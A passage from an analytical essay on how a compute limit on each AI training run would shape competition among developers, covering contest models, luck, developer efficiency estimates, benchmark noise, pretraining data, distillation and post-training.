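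Under a compute limit on each training run, a developer that can't make its final run any larger could still spend more on data, experiments or researchers. If its rivals can do so on the same terms, the developer willing to spend the most remains the favourite, as it would be without a limit. Capability would cost more and probably arrive later, but the outcome of the race would be no more random.

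In their reply, Che and Gale accept this result but point out that it depends on the limit raising both sides' costs in the same way. They consider two lobbyists who compete with both money and effort, where the stronger is relatively better at raising money and so relies on it more. A limit on money can then raise the stronger lobbyist's costs without changing the weaker's. This makes the competition closer and raises total costs, and the weaker lobbyist usually wins more often.

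A simple version of their model shows how much this can matter. If a unit of score costs the stronger bidder k₁ and the weaker k₂, the weaker wins with probability

(v₂/(2·v₁))·(k₁/k₂)

as long as the stronger could still afford the higher score. With equal costs this is 30%. If the limit leaves the stronger bidder with costs 20% above its rival's, it becomes 36%. If the stronger bidder's costs are 20% lower, because it is better at whatever the limit leaves free, it falls to 24%. Che and Gale analyse only limits that narrow the gap, but the formula works in both directions.

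If a compute limit applies to each training run, the AI company with the most chips might find it easiest to compensate, because it could use its chips for experiments and synthetic data instead, so the limit wouldn't necessarily hurt it.

A head start and a way around the limit can also occur together. *Soft Money and Campaign Finance Reform* (Pastine and Pastine, 2013) studies a cap on direct donations that lobbyists can get around by funding outside groups, which the politician values less. A cap low enough to matter can reduce the chance of winning for the lobbyist whom the politician doesn't favour, and never raises it. But the effect can be far smaller than under a cap that lobbyists can't get around. The table applies Pastine and Pastine's models to the two bidders, with a cap of 2.9, a head start of 0.5 and, in the last column, a substitute that costs twice as much.

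| Who has the head start | Weaker bidder's chance with no limit | With a rigid limit | With a limit both can get around at double cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Stronger bidder | 30% | 7% | 27% |
| Weaker bidder | 30% | 93% | 32% |

The limit changes the race most in the middle column. In the last column, even a substitute that is half as efficient brings the chances almost back to where they would be without a limit, so the availability of substitutes matters at least as much as the level of the limit.

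A stricter cap can also make the head start matter less. When the stronger bidder has the head start, the weaker bidder's chance of winning is lowest, at 25%, with a cap of 5. At that cap, only the weaker bidder ever needs the expensive substitute, because it has to outspend its opponent to win. With a cap of zero, both bidders have to use the substitute for everything, and the weaker bidder's chance is back to 29%.

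AI developers are probably between the last two columns. They can move money quickly into customer-facing compute, paid data and bigger experiments. Experienced researchers are harder to find at short notice, and some data isn't for sale. The limit would be closer to rigid over a few months than over several years, because developers would have less time to build substitutes.

### Luck

Everything so far assumes that the higher score always wins, but developers can't fully predict how a model will turn out. A training run may go unusually well, or a promising method may fail at full scale. If luck affects the results enough, a small advantage no longer guarantees a win.

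Suppose that two developers both train at the limit. One has an edge of h, and each model's score also includes a random amount from a normal distribution, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The two random amounts are independent, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of s√2. The leader wins unless luck favours the other developer by more than h, which gives it a chance of

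Φ(h/(s√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below x. With no edge, the formula gives 50%, the same as the coin flip. The table also shows a race among five developers, in which one has the edge and the other four are level with each other.

| Edge divided by luck (h/s) | Leader's chance against one rival | Leader's chance against four rivals |
|---|---|---|
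| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 33% |
| 1 | 76% | 49% |
| 2 | 92% | 79% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% |

The leader's chance of winning rises smoothly with the size of its edge. A very small edge raises it only slightly above 50%, whereas one that small gave the leader a 93% chance in the head-start auction. With more rivals, the leader is less likely to win, because any one of them might get lucky. But a leader whose edge is as large as the typical luck in one model still wins almost half the time in a field of five.

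The formula assumes equal spending, but a developer that expects to lose might not want to spend up to the limit. Economists model this problem as a rank-order tournament, which Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen developed in 1981 to explain why firms pay workers by their rank against each other. In their model, a worker's output depends on effort and luck, and the worker tries harder as long as the better chance of the prize is worth the extra effort.

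Matching a stronger bidder at the cap can also be better for the weaker bidder than bidding nothing. Suppose the stronger bidder has an edge of 0.5, s is 1 and the cap is 1.5. If the weaker bidder matches a bid at the cap, it wins 36% of the time, for an average gain of about 0.67. If it bids nothing, it still wins 8% of the time by luck, for an average gain of 0.47. The stronger bidder also does best at the cap, so both spend up to the limit. Without luck, the weaker bidder would have less than a 2% chance of winning with the same edge and cap.

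At a cap of 2.9, the weaker bidder would rather stay out, because a 36% chance of a prize worth 6 is worth less than the 2.9 it would have to spend. This is nearly Szech's condition again, with luck now determining q, the weaker bidder's chance of winning when both spend the same amount. But a bidder who spends less than its opponent may also win by luck, so matching the opponent has to be better than spending less, as well as better than staying out.

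Luck also changes the earlier example of a $3 billion run at the limit. If first place is worth $15 billion to the laggard and it can't win without the run, the run is worthwhile when it gives the laggard more than a 20% chance of winning, ignoring what a second-best model earns. Against one rival, the laggard has that chance if the leader's edge is less than about 1.2 times s. A laggard further behind would train at the limit only if second place were also worth something to it.

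Developers may not know who has the edge. If each thinks it has an even chance, both will train at the limit under the same condition as in Che and Gale's original model. Yet if luck has little effect, the same developer would win every rerun of the race, even though neither could predict the winner.

The number of rounds also matters. Luck that is independent from one model to the next tends to even out over many rounds, while a lasting edge helps in every one. A leader with a 64% chance of winning each round has an 81% chance of winning at least five out of nine. So the developer with the edge is more likely to have the best model most of the time than to have it on a given date. If the prize is to be first to some decisive capability, such as automating AI research, only one round may count, and luck could easily decide it.

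The normal distribution is a convenient assumption, and real luck may include a few very large successes and failures. But with any reasonable distribution, the leader's chance depends on the size of its edge relative to luck. A three-month lead would be almost decisive if luck usually shifted a model's progress by less than two weeks, but it would matter little if the shift were often half a year. Predicting the race therefore requires an estimate of how large the lasting edge is, relative to luck, among developers who train with the same compute.

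## How much developers differ when training compute is equal

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) come closest to measuring how much developers differ at equal training compute. They gathered benchmark scores and training compute for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, then estimated how much of the difference in scores comes from compute, how much from the developer, and how much from neither.

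### A regression on 809 models

The benchmark is MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Mertens and colleagues calculate each model's compute as six times its parameters times its training tokens, and fit the equation

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

where y is the model's score after a correction for guessing and C is its training compute. The term δ is the same for every model from the same period, so it captures progress that the whole field shares. The term ν is the same for every model from one developer and estimates that developer's lasting edge. Whatever is particular to the individual model goes into ε.

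The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. β also converts the other terms into compute, so a developer with an effect of ν does as well as a typical small developer would with 10^(ν/β) times the compute. By the same conversion, shared progress between the first period and the last was equivalent to 7.5 times the compute.

Mertens and colleagues estimate how much of the variation in scores each factor explains by adding the factors to the regression in every possible order and averaging how much each one improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation, the developer for about 18% and shared progress for about 3%. The other 47% is model-to-model variation. For the 122 models from ten major developers, compute accounts for 45%, the developer for 14%, shared progress for about 5% and model-to-model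 variation for 36%. When they split those 122 models at the median compute, model-to-model variation is 39% among the larger models and 32% among the smaller ones, and the developer's share reaches 34% in one of the halves.

All ten major developers are more efficient than the small ones, by a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek, about 5 for Meta, 6 for Google, 7 for Alibaba's Qwen models, 9 for Anthropic, 10 for OpenAI, 13 for xAI, 23 for the Chinese company 01.AI, and about 60 for Microsoft and Nvidia. The figures for Microsoft and Nvidia are probably this high partly because of how the regression counts compute. It includes only a model's own parameters and tokens, so if a larger model generated the training data, it leaves out the larger model's compute. A limit on each training run might well leave that compute out too.

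These factors are very uncertain. OpenAI's ranges from 1.4 to 79 within one standard error. Comparisons among the leading companies also depend heavily on which models are in the sample, as the table shows. The table gives each developer's efficiency as a multiple of Meta's, calculated from the regression coefficients.

| Developer | All 809 models | 122 from major developers | Larger half of the 122 |
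|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2.8 | 1.8 | 52 |
| OpenAI | 2.2 | 1.8 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 1.8 | 1.6 | 18 |
| Alibaba | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Google | 1.3 | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 1.0 | 7.4 |

Google is behind xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic in two of the samples and ahead of all three in the other. The numbers in the last column are so large partly because compute improves scores more slowly among large models, so the same difference in score corresponds to a bigger compute factor. That column also covers only 61 models, and the compute figures for the big proprietary ones are outside estimates. Among the four American companies other than Meta, the gap between the most and least efficient is 2.2-fold, 1.4-fold or 6.6-fold, depending on the sample. A lasting two- or threefold edge at the frontier is therefore plausible, but the data don't show which developer has it.

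Models from the same developer differ by more than that. After the regression accounts for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

### What an equal limit leaves in place

The most widely noticed finding is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. It comes from using the regression to compare the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By the estimates Mertens and colleagues use, GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times as much compute to train. Its log-odds of a correct answer were 2.5 higher. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer 0.3, but GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it was inefficient for an OpenAI model. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute.

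That conclusion is reasonable for a race without a compute limit, but it may not hold under one. If every developer trains with the same compute, the 2.9 no longer applies, and neither does the 0.7 if the models come out at about the same time. Any difference between two models must then come from the developer's effect and the model-to-model variation, even though both looked small next to a 5,000-fold difference in compute.

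When training compute is equal, the developer accounts for a little over a quarter of the remaining variation, both in the full sample (18 parts, against 47 for everything else) and among the major developers (14 against 36). Where the developer's share of the total variation is 34%, it accounts for about half of what remains. Suppose we pick two developers at random and compare one model from each. If the developer effect and the rest of the variation both follow normal distributions, the more efficient developer would have the better model about two-thirds of the time when the developer accounts for a little over a quarter of the remaining variation, and about three-quarters of the time when it accounts for half. These odds are rough because the shares depend on how much compute varied in the sample and which developers were in it.

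### Turning efficiency gaps into odds

The luck formula gives the odds for an edge of a particular size. A factor of 41 is 1.61 powers of ten. In a normal distribution, the 90th and 10th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation, s, is about 0.63 powers of ten. A threefold edge is 0.48 powers of ten, and the developer that has it wins with probability

Φ(0.48/(0.63·√2)) ≈ 70%

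A tenfold edge wins about 87% of the time. These percentages illustrate scale and are not forecasts. The middle column of the table uses the 41-fold gap, and the last column assumes that luck is half as large as that gap implies. Mertens and colleagues also ran their analysis on MATH Level 5, a test of hard mathematics problems, where the gap was 186-fold.

| Lasting edge | Luck as large as the MATH gap | Luck as large as the MMLU-Pro gap | Half the MMLU-Pro spread |
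|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 56% | 58% | 65% |
| 2-fold | 59% | 63% | 75% |
| 3-fold | 65% | 70% | 86% |
| 10-fold | 79% | 87% | 99% |

Against four evenly matched rivals instead of one, a developer with a threefold edge would have the best model a little over 40% of the time, and one with a tenfold edge would have it about 68% of the time.

The last column may be more accurate for frontier models, because much of the variation the regression leaves unexplained isn't luck. A developer that builds a model for programming doesn't mind if it does worse on a general exam, but the regression counts the lower score as inefficiency. Many of the 809 models also share a base model with others. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 models came from 211 base models, and the regression usually assigns an adapted model the compute of its base. A company presumably tries to make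 its flagship good at nearly everything, so there should be less of this kind of variation among flagships.

The analysis has other weaknesses. Most of the models in the sample are small, and small models may vary more because developers can experiment with them more easily. Errors in the compute estimates add to the apparent differences between models. The regression also assumes that each developer's advantage stays constant for the whole period, so if a company improved faster than the rest of the field, that gain is counted as variation between its models. Most importantly, the data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which have since become the leading models. Repeating the analysis with newer models would require developers to publish their training compute, which they mostly don't. For example, Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models has a column for training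 compute but no figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

### How much identical training runs differ

The random seed is a narrower source of luck and is easier to measure. It is a number that determines a training run's initial weights and usually the order of its data. Researchers can change only the seed and see how much the finished model changes.

Developers that train with equal compute seem to differ very little in their average pretraining scores. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tests for three seeds of a model with 3 billion parameters. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports averages of 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, where the last tenth of training was repeated on three separate sets of data. The three runs shared the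 first nine-tenths of training, so these scores probably understate the variation.

Individual tests are less stable. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens under eight random seeds. Accuracy on several benchmarks varied a great deal, even when the order of the data was fixed and only the initial weights changed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that repeating the same fine-tuning recipe with new seeds moved scores by roughly twice the 3.4-point margin of error of a 1,000-question test. Until then, the researchers had compared recipes as if a second run would give the same result.

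If scores on these tests rise with compute roughly as MMLU-Pro scores do, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 20 points to a score near 50%. The half-point range among the 3-billion-parameter models then corresponds to about 6% more compute, and a 7-point swing from fine-tuning corresponds to a little more than twice as much compute. Both are small next to a 41-fold gap. So when two models from the same developer differ greatly in efficiency, the cause is usually something the developer did differently rather than the random seed.

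If seeds were the only source of luck, the compute limit would add little randomness to the race, because a developer with a 10% edge in pretraining would almost always beat an otherwise equal rival. But no seed experiment measures the risk that a method does well in small trials and then fails at full scale, and all of these studies used models far smaller than a frontier system. The effect of luck at the frontier is probably much larger than the seed variation and much smaller than the 41-fold gap.

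### When the benchmark picks the winner

A test can rank the weaker of two models higher by chance, especially if the test is short. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times on each of three mathematics tests, changing only the seed that governs how a model samples its answers. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests, from the 2024 AIME competition, has only 30 questions, so a single extra correct answer adds about 3 points and can change the ranking.

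A model that always picks its most likely next token gives nearly the same answers every time, so its score is repeatable but not necessarily accurate. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, ran one model three times this way and found a standard deviation below half a point on all five tasks it measured. The paper warns against using that figure to compare models, because more of the uncertainty comes from which questions are in the test. If a model's true score is 50%, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 9 points on a 30-question test and 1.6 points on a 1,000-question test.

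Combining many benchmarks helps, though less than one might hope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its capabilities index estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The calculation allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others and gives a range of plausible capability values for each model.

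In the index data from September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). If the errors in the two scores are independent, there is only about a 61% chance that Fable 5 was really the more capable model. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so the 3 points on either side of an estimate equal two or three months of progress.

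Which developer leads also depends on the choice of benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index in September, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that it led on mathematics but not on software engineering. Two developers at the compute limit could therefore each have the best model for different uses. By November the leaders were newer models from the same two companies, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

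### Public contests with fixed compute

A few public contests already have something like an equal compute limit, on a tiny scale.

In Parameter Golf, OpenAI's eight-week contest, entrants had ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a language model. The official terms list this limit as the "compute cap". Everyone used the same text, and the model and its training code together had to fit into 16 megabytes. The score was the number of bits the model needed per byte of unseen text, so lower was better.

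OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the contest drew more than 1,000 participants and over 2,000 submissions. OpenAI's baseline scored 1.22. According to Runpod, the cloud company that sponsored the contest, entrants lowered this to 1.1228 within five days, and the winner finished at 1.0565 six weeks later. About 60% of the total improvement came in the first five days. The gains came from careful tuning, better compression of the weights, new model components, and methods that let a model keep learning from text it had already been scored on.

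Entries differed even with equal compute, but it was hard to keep an advantage. Entrants submitted their code in public, and most used AI agents, which copied and refined whatever was at the top of the leaderboard. OpenAI highlights nine record-setting submissions from nine different people, none of whom is the overall winner, who went by codemath3000. In a contest this open, inventing a good technique was largely separate from winning.

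The NanoGPT speedrun fixes the loss instead of the compute. Contestants train a small model to a set loss on eight H100s, and the fastest run holds the record. According to *modded-nanogpt*, the project's public code repository, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. That is a 31-fold improvement, but the average record beat the one before it by less than 5%. Even small gains now take many runs. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that carried out about 10,000 runs in two weeks on a variant that counts training steps. The better agent lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% reduction.

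Frontier developers keep their best methods secret, so their edges could grow well beyond 5% before anyone catches up.

### Chinese developers with fewer chips

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers have worked for years under a tighter compute constraint than American developers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

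Even so, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of only seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, puts the gap at six to 18 months and blames a shortage of compute, not talent, according to *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026). If he is right, equal compute would nearly close the gap, though he has an interest in blaming compute. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) points to another factor, an American crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). To the extent that Chinese developers have kept up by distillation, their results are weaker evidence of how efficiently they would train on their own.

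The constraint may also be looser than it appears. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published weights of recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group and found numerical patterns that match Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. The patterns show which hardware created the initial weights, and the same hardware probably did the training.

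Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is the strongest Chinese model in the September index data, at 157.3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. On the index, K3 is about 5 points behind Fable 5, a gap that benchmark error can't easily explain.

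Comparing the Chinese developers with each other is perhaps more informative, since all of them are short of chips. By Epoch AI's scores, the lead among Chinese models changed ten times between January 2025 and July 2026, passing between DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. The overall lead changed five times in the same period, and OpenAI held it for most of those months. Three of the ten Chinese changes were by less than half a point, so they may not have been real. Staggered release dates would also make the lead rotate among equally good developers while scores are rising this fast, and companies that publish their weights are easy to copy. But the pattern is what one would expect if none of the four had a lasting advantage much larger than the variation from one model to the next.

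## Pretraining data

A compute limit restricts how much text a model can train on, but not which text. Training on a token takes about six operations per parameter, whether the token comes from a physics textbook or a page of spam, so a developer that replaces the spam with the textbook gets a better model from the same amount of compute. Better data also lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls a compute efficiency gain.

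### Turning web pages into a training set

Much of the public text for pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used it for a competition that resembles a race under a compute limit. At each of five sizes, every entrant trains the same model with the same code and compute, and can change only the data. The organisers ran 416 experiments to find out which steps in preparing the data matter. The scores below are averages over 22 tasks, on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100.

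Extraction turns a web page's code into plain text. Common Crawl supplies text that has already been extracted, but using better extraction tools instead raised the score of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 20.7 to more than 24. Deduplication removes repeated passages, which a model would otherwise tend to memorise. The two deduplication methods that Li and colleagues compared gave nearly identical results.

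Filtering made a large difference. A small classifier learns to recognise good text from examples, scores every page, and keeps the top 10%. The result depends heavily on the examples. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia and 41.0 when they were sample answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were little help in choosing training text.

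The last step is choosing which sources to mix. Adding Wikipedia, books, code and scientific papers to loosely filtered web text raised scores by up to 2.2 points, but adding them to the best-filtered text lowered its score by 1.2 points.

Li and colleagues also trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 280 billion tokens from their own public dataset and another on the same number from FineWeb-Edu, also a public dataset of filtered web text. The first model scored 48.9 and the second scored 41.9. A model trained on half as many tokens from their dataset, and so with half the compute, still scored 44.1, so choosing the better dataset raised the score more than doubling the compute did.

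### Data against model design

An experiment from September 2026 measured how much data has contributed compared with model design. Two researchers took one open training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with combinations of them, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a trained classifier. The researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

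At the largest budget, data improvements raised efficiency 12-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year, and model improvements raised it 3.7-fold, or about 1.24-fold a year. The two effects were largely independent. At one budget, the sum of a data effect and a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the combinations of data and model. A developer with better text can therefore expect to benefit from it whatever model design it uses.

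The efficiency gains from the recipe and the dataset don't multiply. Measured directly, the 2025 recipe and dataset together were about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 pair, a gain of 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold.

The two researchers give several reasons for doubting that these numbers hold at the frontier. Their largest run used a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Poor text harms small models more because they have little capacity, while a large model may be able to absorb nearly anything. Many advances in model design are meant to stop very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that a small run can't show. Most of the datasets are different selections from Common Crawl, so the experiment leaves out newly collected and synthetic text.

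Some evidence supports the idea that large models can absorb nearly anything. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, unfiltered and with five filters. Given enough passes through the text, models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered version. Some even improved when the researchers added documents with the words in random order.

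But that approach uses an enormous amount of compute. Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text from the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl in Li and colleagues' collection would start to outperform a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP. They put today's frontier near 5 × 10²⁶, about 2,000 times lower. Skill at filtering might eventually stop mattering in an unrestricted race, but a compute limit would keep every developer in the range where it still matters.

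### When good text runs out

Strict filtering leaves less text to train on. The dataset that Li and colleagues built contains 3.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb for using compute efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, or nearly five passes through that dataset.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured what those extra passes add. A token in the second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. As the passes continue, the average value of repeated tokens falls, and it reaches half that of fresh ones after about

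R = 2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D is the number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, this gives 5.5 passes, so the run above would come close to that point. Eventually more compute makes the model worse. With 500 million distinct tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss for a model of 164 million parameters after 5.3 passes. Their models are tiny by frontier standards, and real developers have newer crawls, code and other languages to draw on, so the comparison is only a rough guide to when text becomes scarce.

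The amount of text a run needs grows with the square root of its compute if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same kind of run would need about 5.8 trillion tokens, or one and a half passes. A tight limit therefore makes a large stock of text less valuable, but does not reduce the value of being able to choose good text.

Developers can also repeat scarce text inside a mixture. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) found in more than 2,000 training runs that models could use a small collection 15 to 20 times when it was mixed with fresh text. A private archive of 100 billion tokens, repeated 15 times, would fill about 8% of an 18-trillion-token run. But beyond some point, a looser filter works better than more repetition. After 30 billion training tokens, a mixture using the top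 1% of pages had a loss of 2.80, compared with 2.33 for a set from the top 10%.

### Synthetic text

A developer that runs short of good text can have a model write more. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes training a 300-million-parameter model with only 200 million tokens of real web text. Adding simple rephrasings of that text lowered the loss as much as 1.48 times as much real text would have, and a more elaborate method was equivalent to 1.80 times as much. These methods save text, not compute, because the model without synthetic text could already train for as long as was useful. They would help most where a shortage of good text is what limits training.

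The gain also seems to persist after later training. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained with synthetic text scored 4.1 points higher than one trained on repeated real text, and the lead was still 3.7 points after fine-tuning. The method uses compute beyond pretraining to train a generator by reinforcement learning and run it, over three rounds.

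If a limit on each training run did not count the compute used to generate training text, a developer with spare chips could use them to produce better text for the run without exceeding the limit. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap would close much of this gap because it counts data generation as capabilities work.

### Data that rivals can't download

Anyone can download Common Crawl. Books, news archives and records of how customers use a model are harder to get, but a developer that has them isn't always the only one.

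Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, around $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works, to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement isn't a market price, and a rival could buy and scan copies of the same books. At perhaps 100,000 tokens a book, the collection would come to about 50 billion tokens, less than 0.3% of an 18-trillion-token run. An exclusive licence would prevent rivals from buying the same archive, but the archive would have to be very large or unusually useful to change the result of a frontier run.

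A developer with more customers collects more customer records, which contain real tasks, failed attempts and corrections that web pages mostly lack. Cases of misuse are the best evidence that developers value these records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi saved its own users' sessions and replayed them through Claude to make training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered one model for free partly to collect such sessions. Another Chinese company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

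A developer's customer records aren't entirely private, at least when customers reach its models through intermediaries. It's unclear how much these records improve a model, and the known cases mostly concern post-training.

### Training on a rival's outputs

Companies routinely use distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher), to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. When the teacher belongs to a rival, the student gains some of the benefit of the rival's training compute, and none of that compute counts towards the student's limit.

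The known distillation campaigns grew quickly in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days. Alibaba's prompts made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, and Alibaba used the results to fine-tune its Qwen models.

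These counts come from an injured party. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, goes further. It calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and credits it with much shorter timelines and lower costs. Some of its details should be treated with caution. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out months after R1.

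It is harder to tell how far distillation has narrowed the gap. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by that November. It was smallest well before the largest known distillation campaigns. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese developers have also made real engineering gains, and that benchmark scores can't separate these from the effects of distillation.

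Anthropic's new defences against distillation may now be providing a better test. The company's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that they have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a 10- to 100-fold drop for reasoning text. If distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and other American developers put up similar defences, Chinese models should fall further behind over their next few releases. If they don't, the agencies have probably overstated distillation's importance.

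Distillation mostly helps a developer catch up. A student model might overtake its teachers by combining their strengths, but its developer first needs access to them. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. Zhipu gave up on distilling hacking skills from Claude Fable because of that model's safeguards and turned to less protected models.

### How long a data advantage lasts

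Luck probably plays a small part in pretraining data, because developers can test a dataset on small models before committing to it. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data and found that the scores of 2.8-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.98 with those of 7-billion-parameter models. For 412-million-parameter models, the correlation was still 0.84. But a frontier run is thousands of times larger than any of these, and Mohri and colleagues' results show that a ranking can reverse with enough compute, so developers may still choose the wrong dataset.

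Money can buy much of the rest, including books, licences and the compute to write synthetic text. A rival can't easily buy knowledge of which text makes a model better, because developers publish little about their datasets and the right choices aren't obvious. If a developer were a year ahead in this knowledge and private progress matched the public rate of about 1.5-fold a year, its lead would be equivalent to having about 1.5 times the compute. By the estimates based on Mertens and colleagues' data, it would then have the better model 58% to 65% of the time against one otherwise equal rival.

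Pretraining data is therefore mainly something well-funded developers can buy, though the developer that selects it best gains a modest advantage. That advantage lasts only while its selection methods stay secret, and distillation can reduce it even then. Exclusive customer records could provide a longer-lasting advantage, but they are likely to matter more after pretraining than during it.

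## Post-training

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. If someone types a question, the model may answer it or may add three more questions, since both are common on the web. Post-training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, writes working code and carries out long tasks. According to Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that connects a model to tools and files) lets it apply it. One developer can therefore build a much better assistant than another with the same text and compute if it is better at post-training and building the harness.

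### What each step does and whether a limit counts it

Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to reproduce good answers to prompts, written by people or by other models. This takes little compute because the examples contain far less text than a pretraining corpus. Post-training also gives a model its personality, which can matter to customers as much as its ability. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* recommended OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for intellectually hard tasks but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for most questions that don't involve code, and noted that people strongly disliked GPT-5.2's personality.

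A compute limit would cover fine-tuning but might not cover generating the examples. Suppose a model solves one problem in ten, and its developer fine-tunes the next version on the correct attempts. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If all attempts are equally long, the developer generates ten tokens for each one it keeps, so each kept token takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on. A limit that excluded generation would leave out more than three-quarters of the compute.

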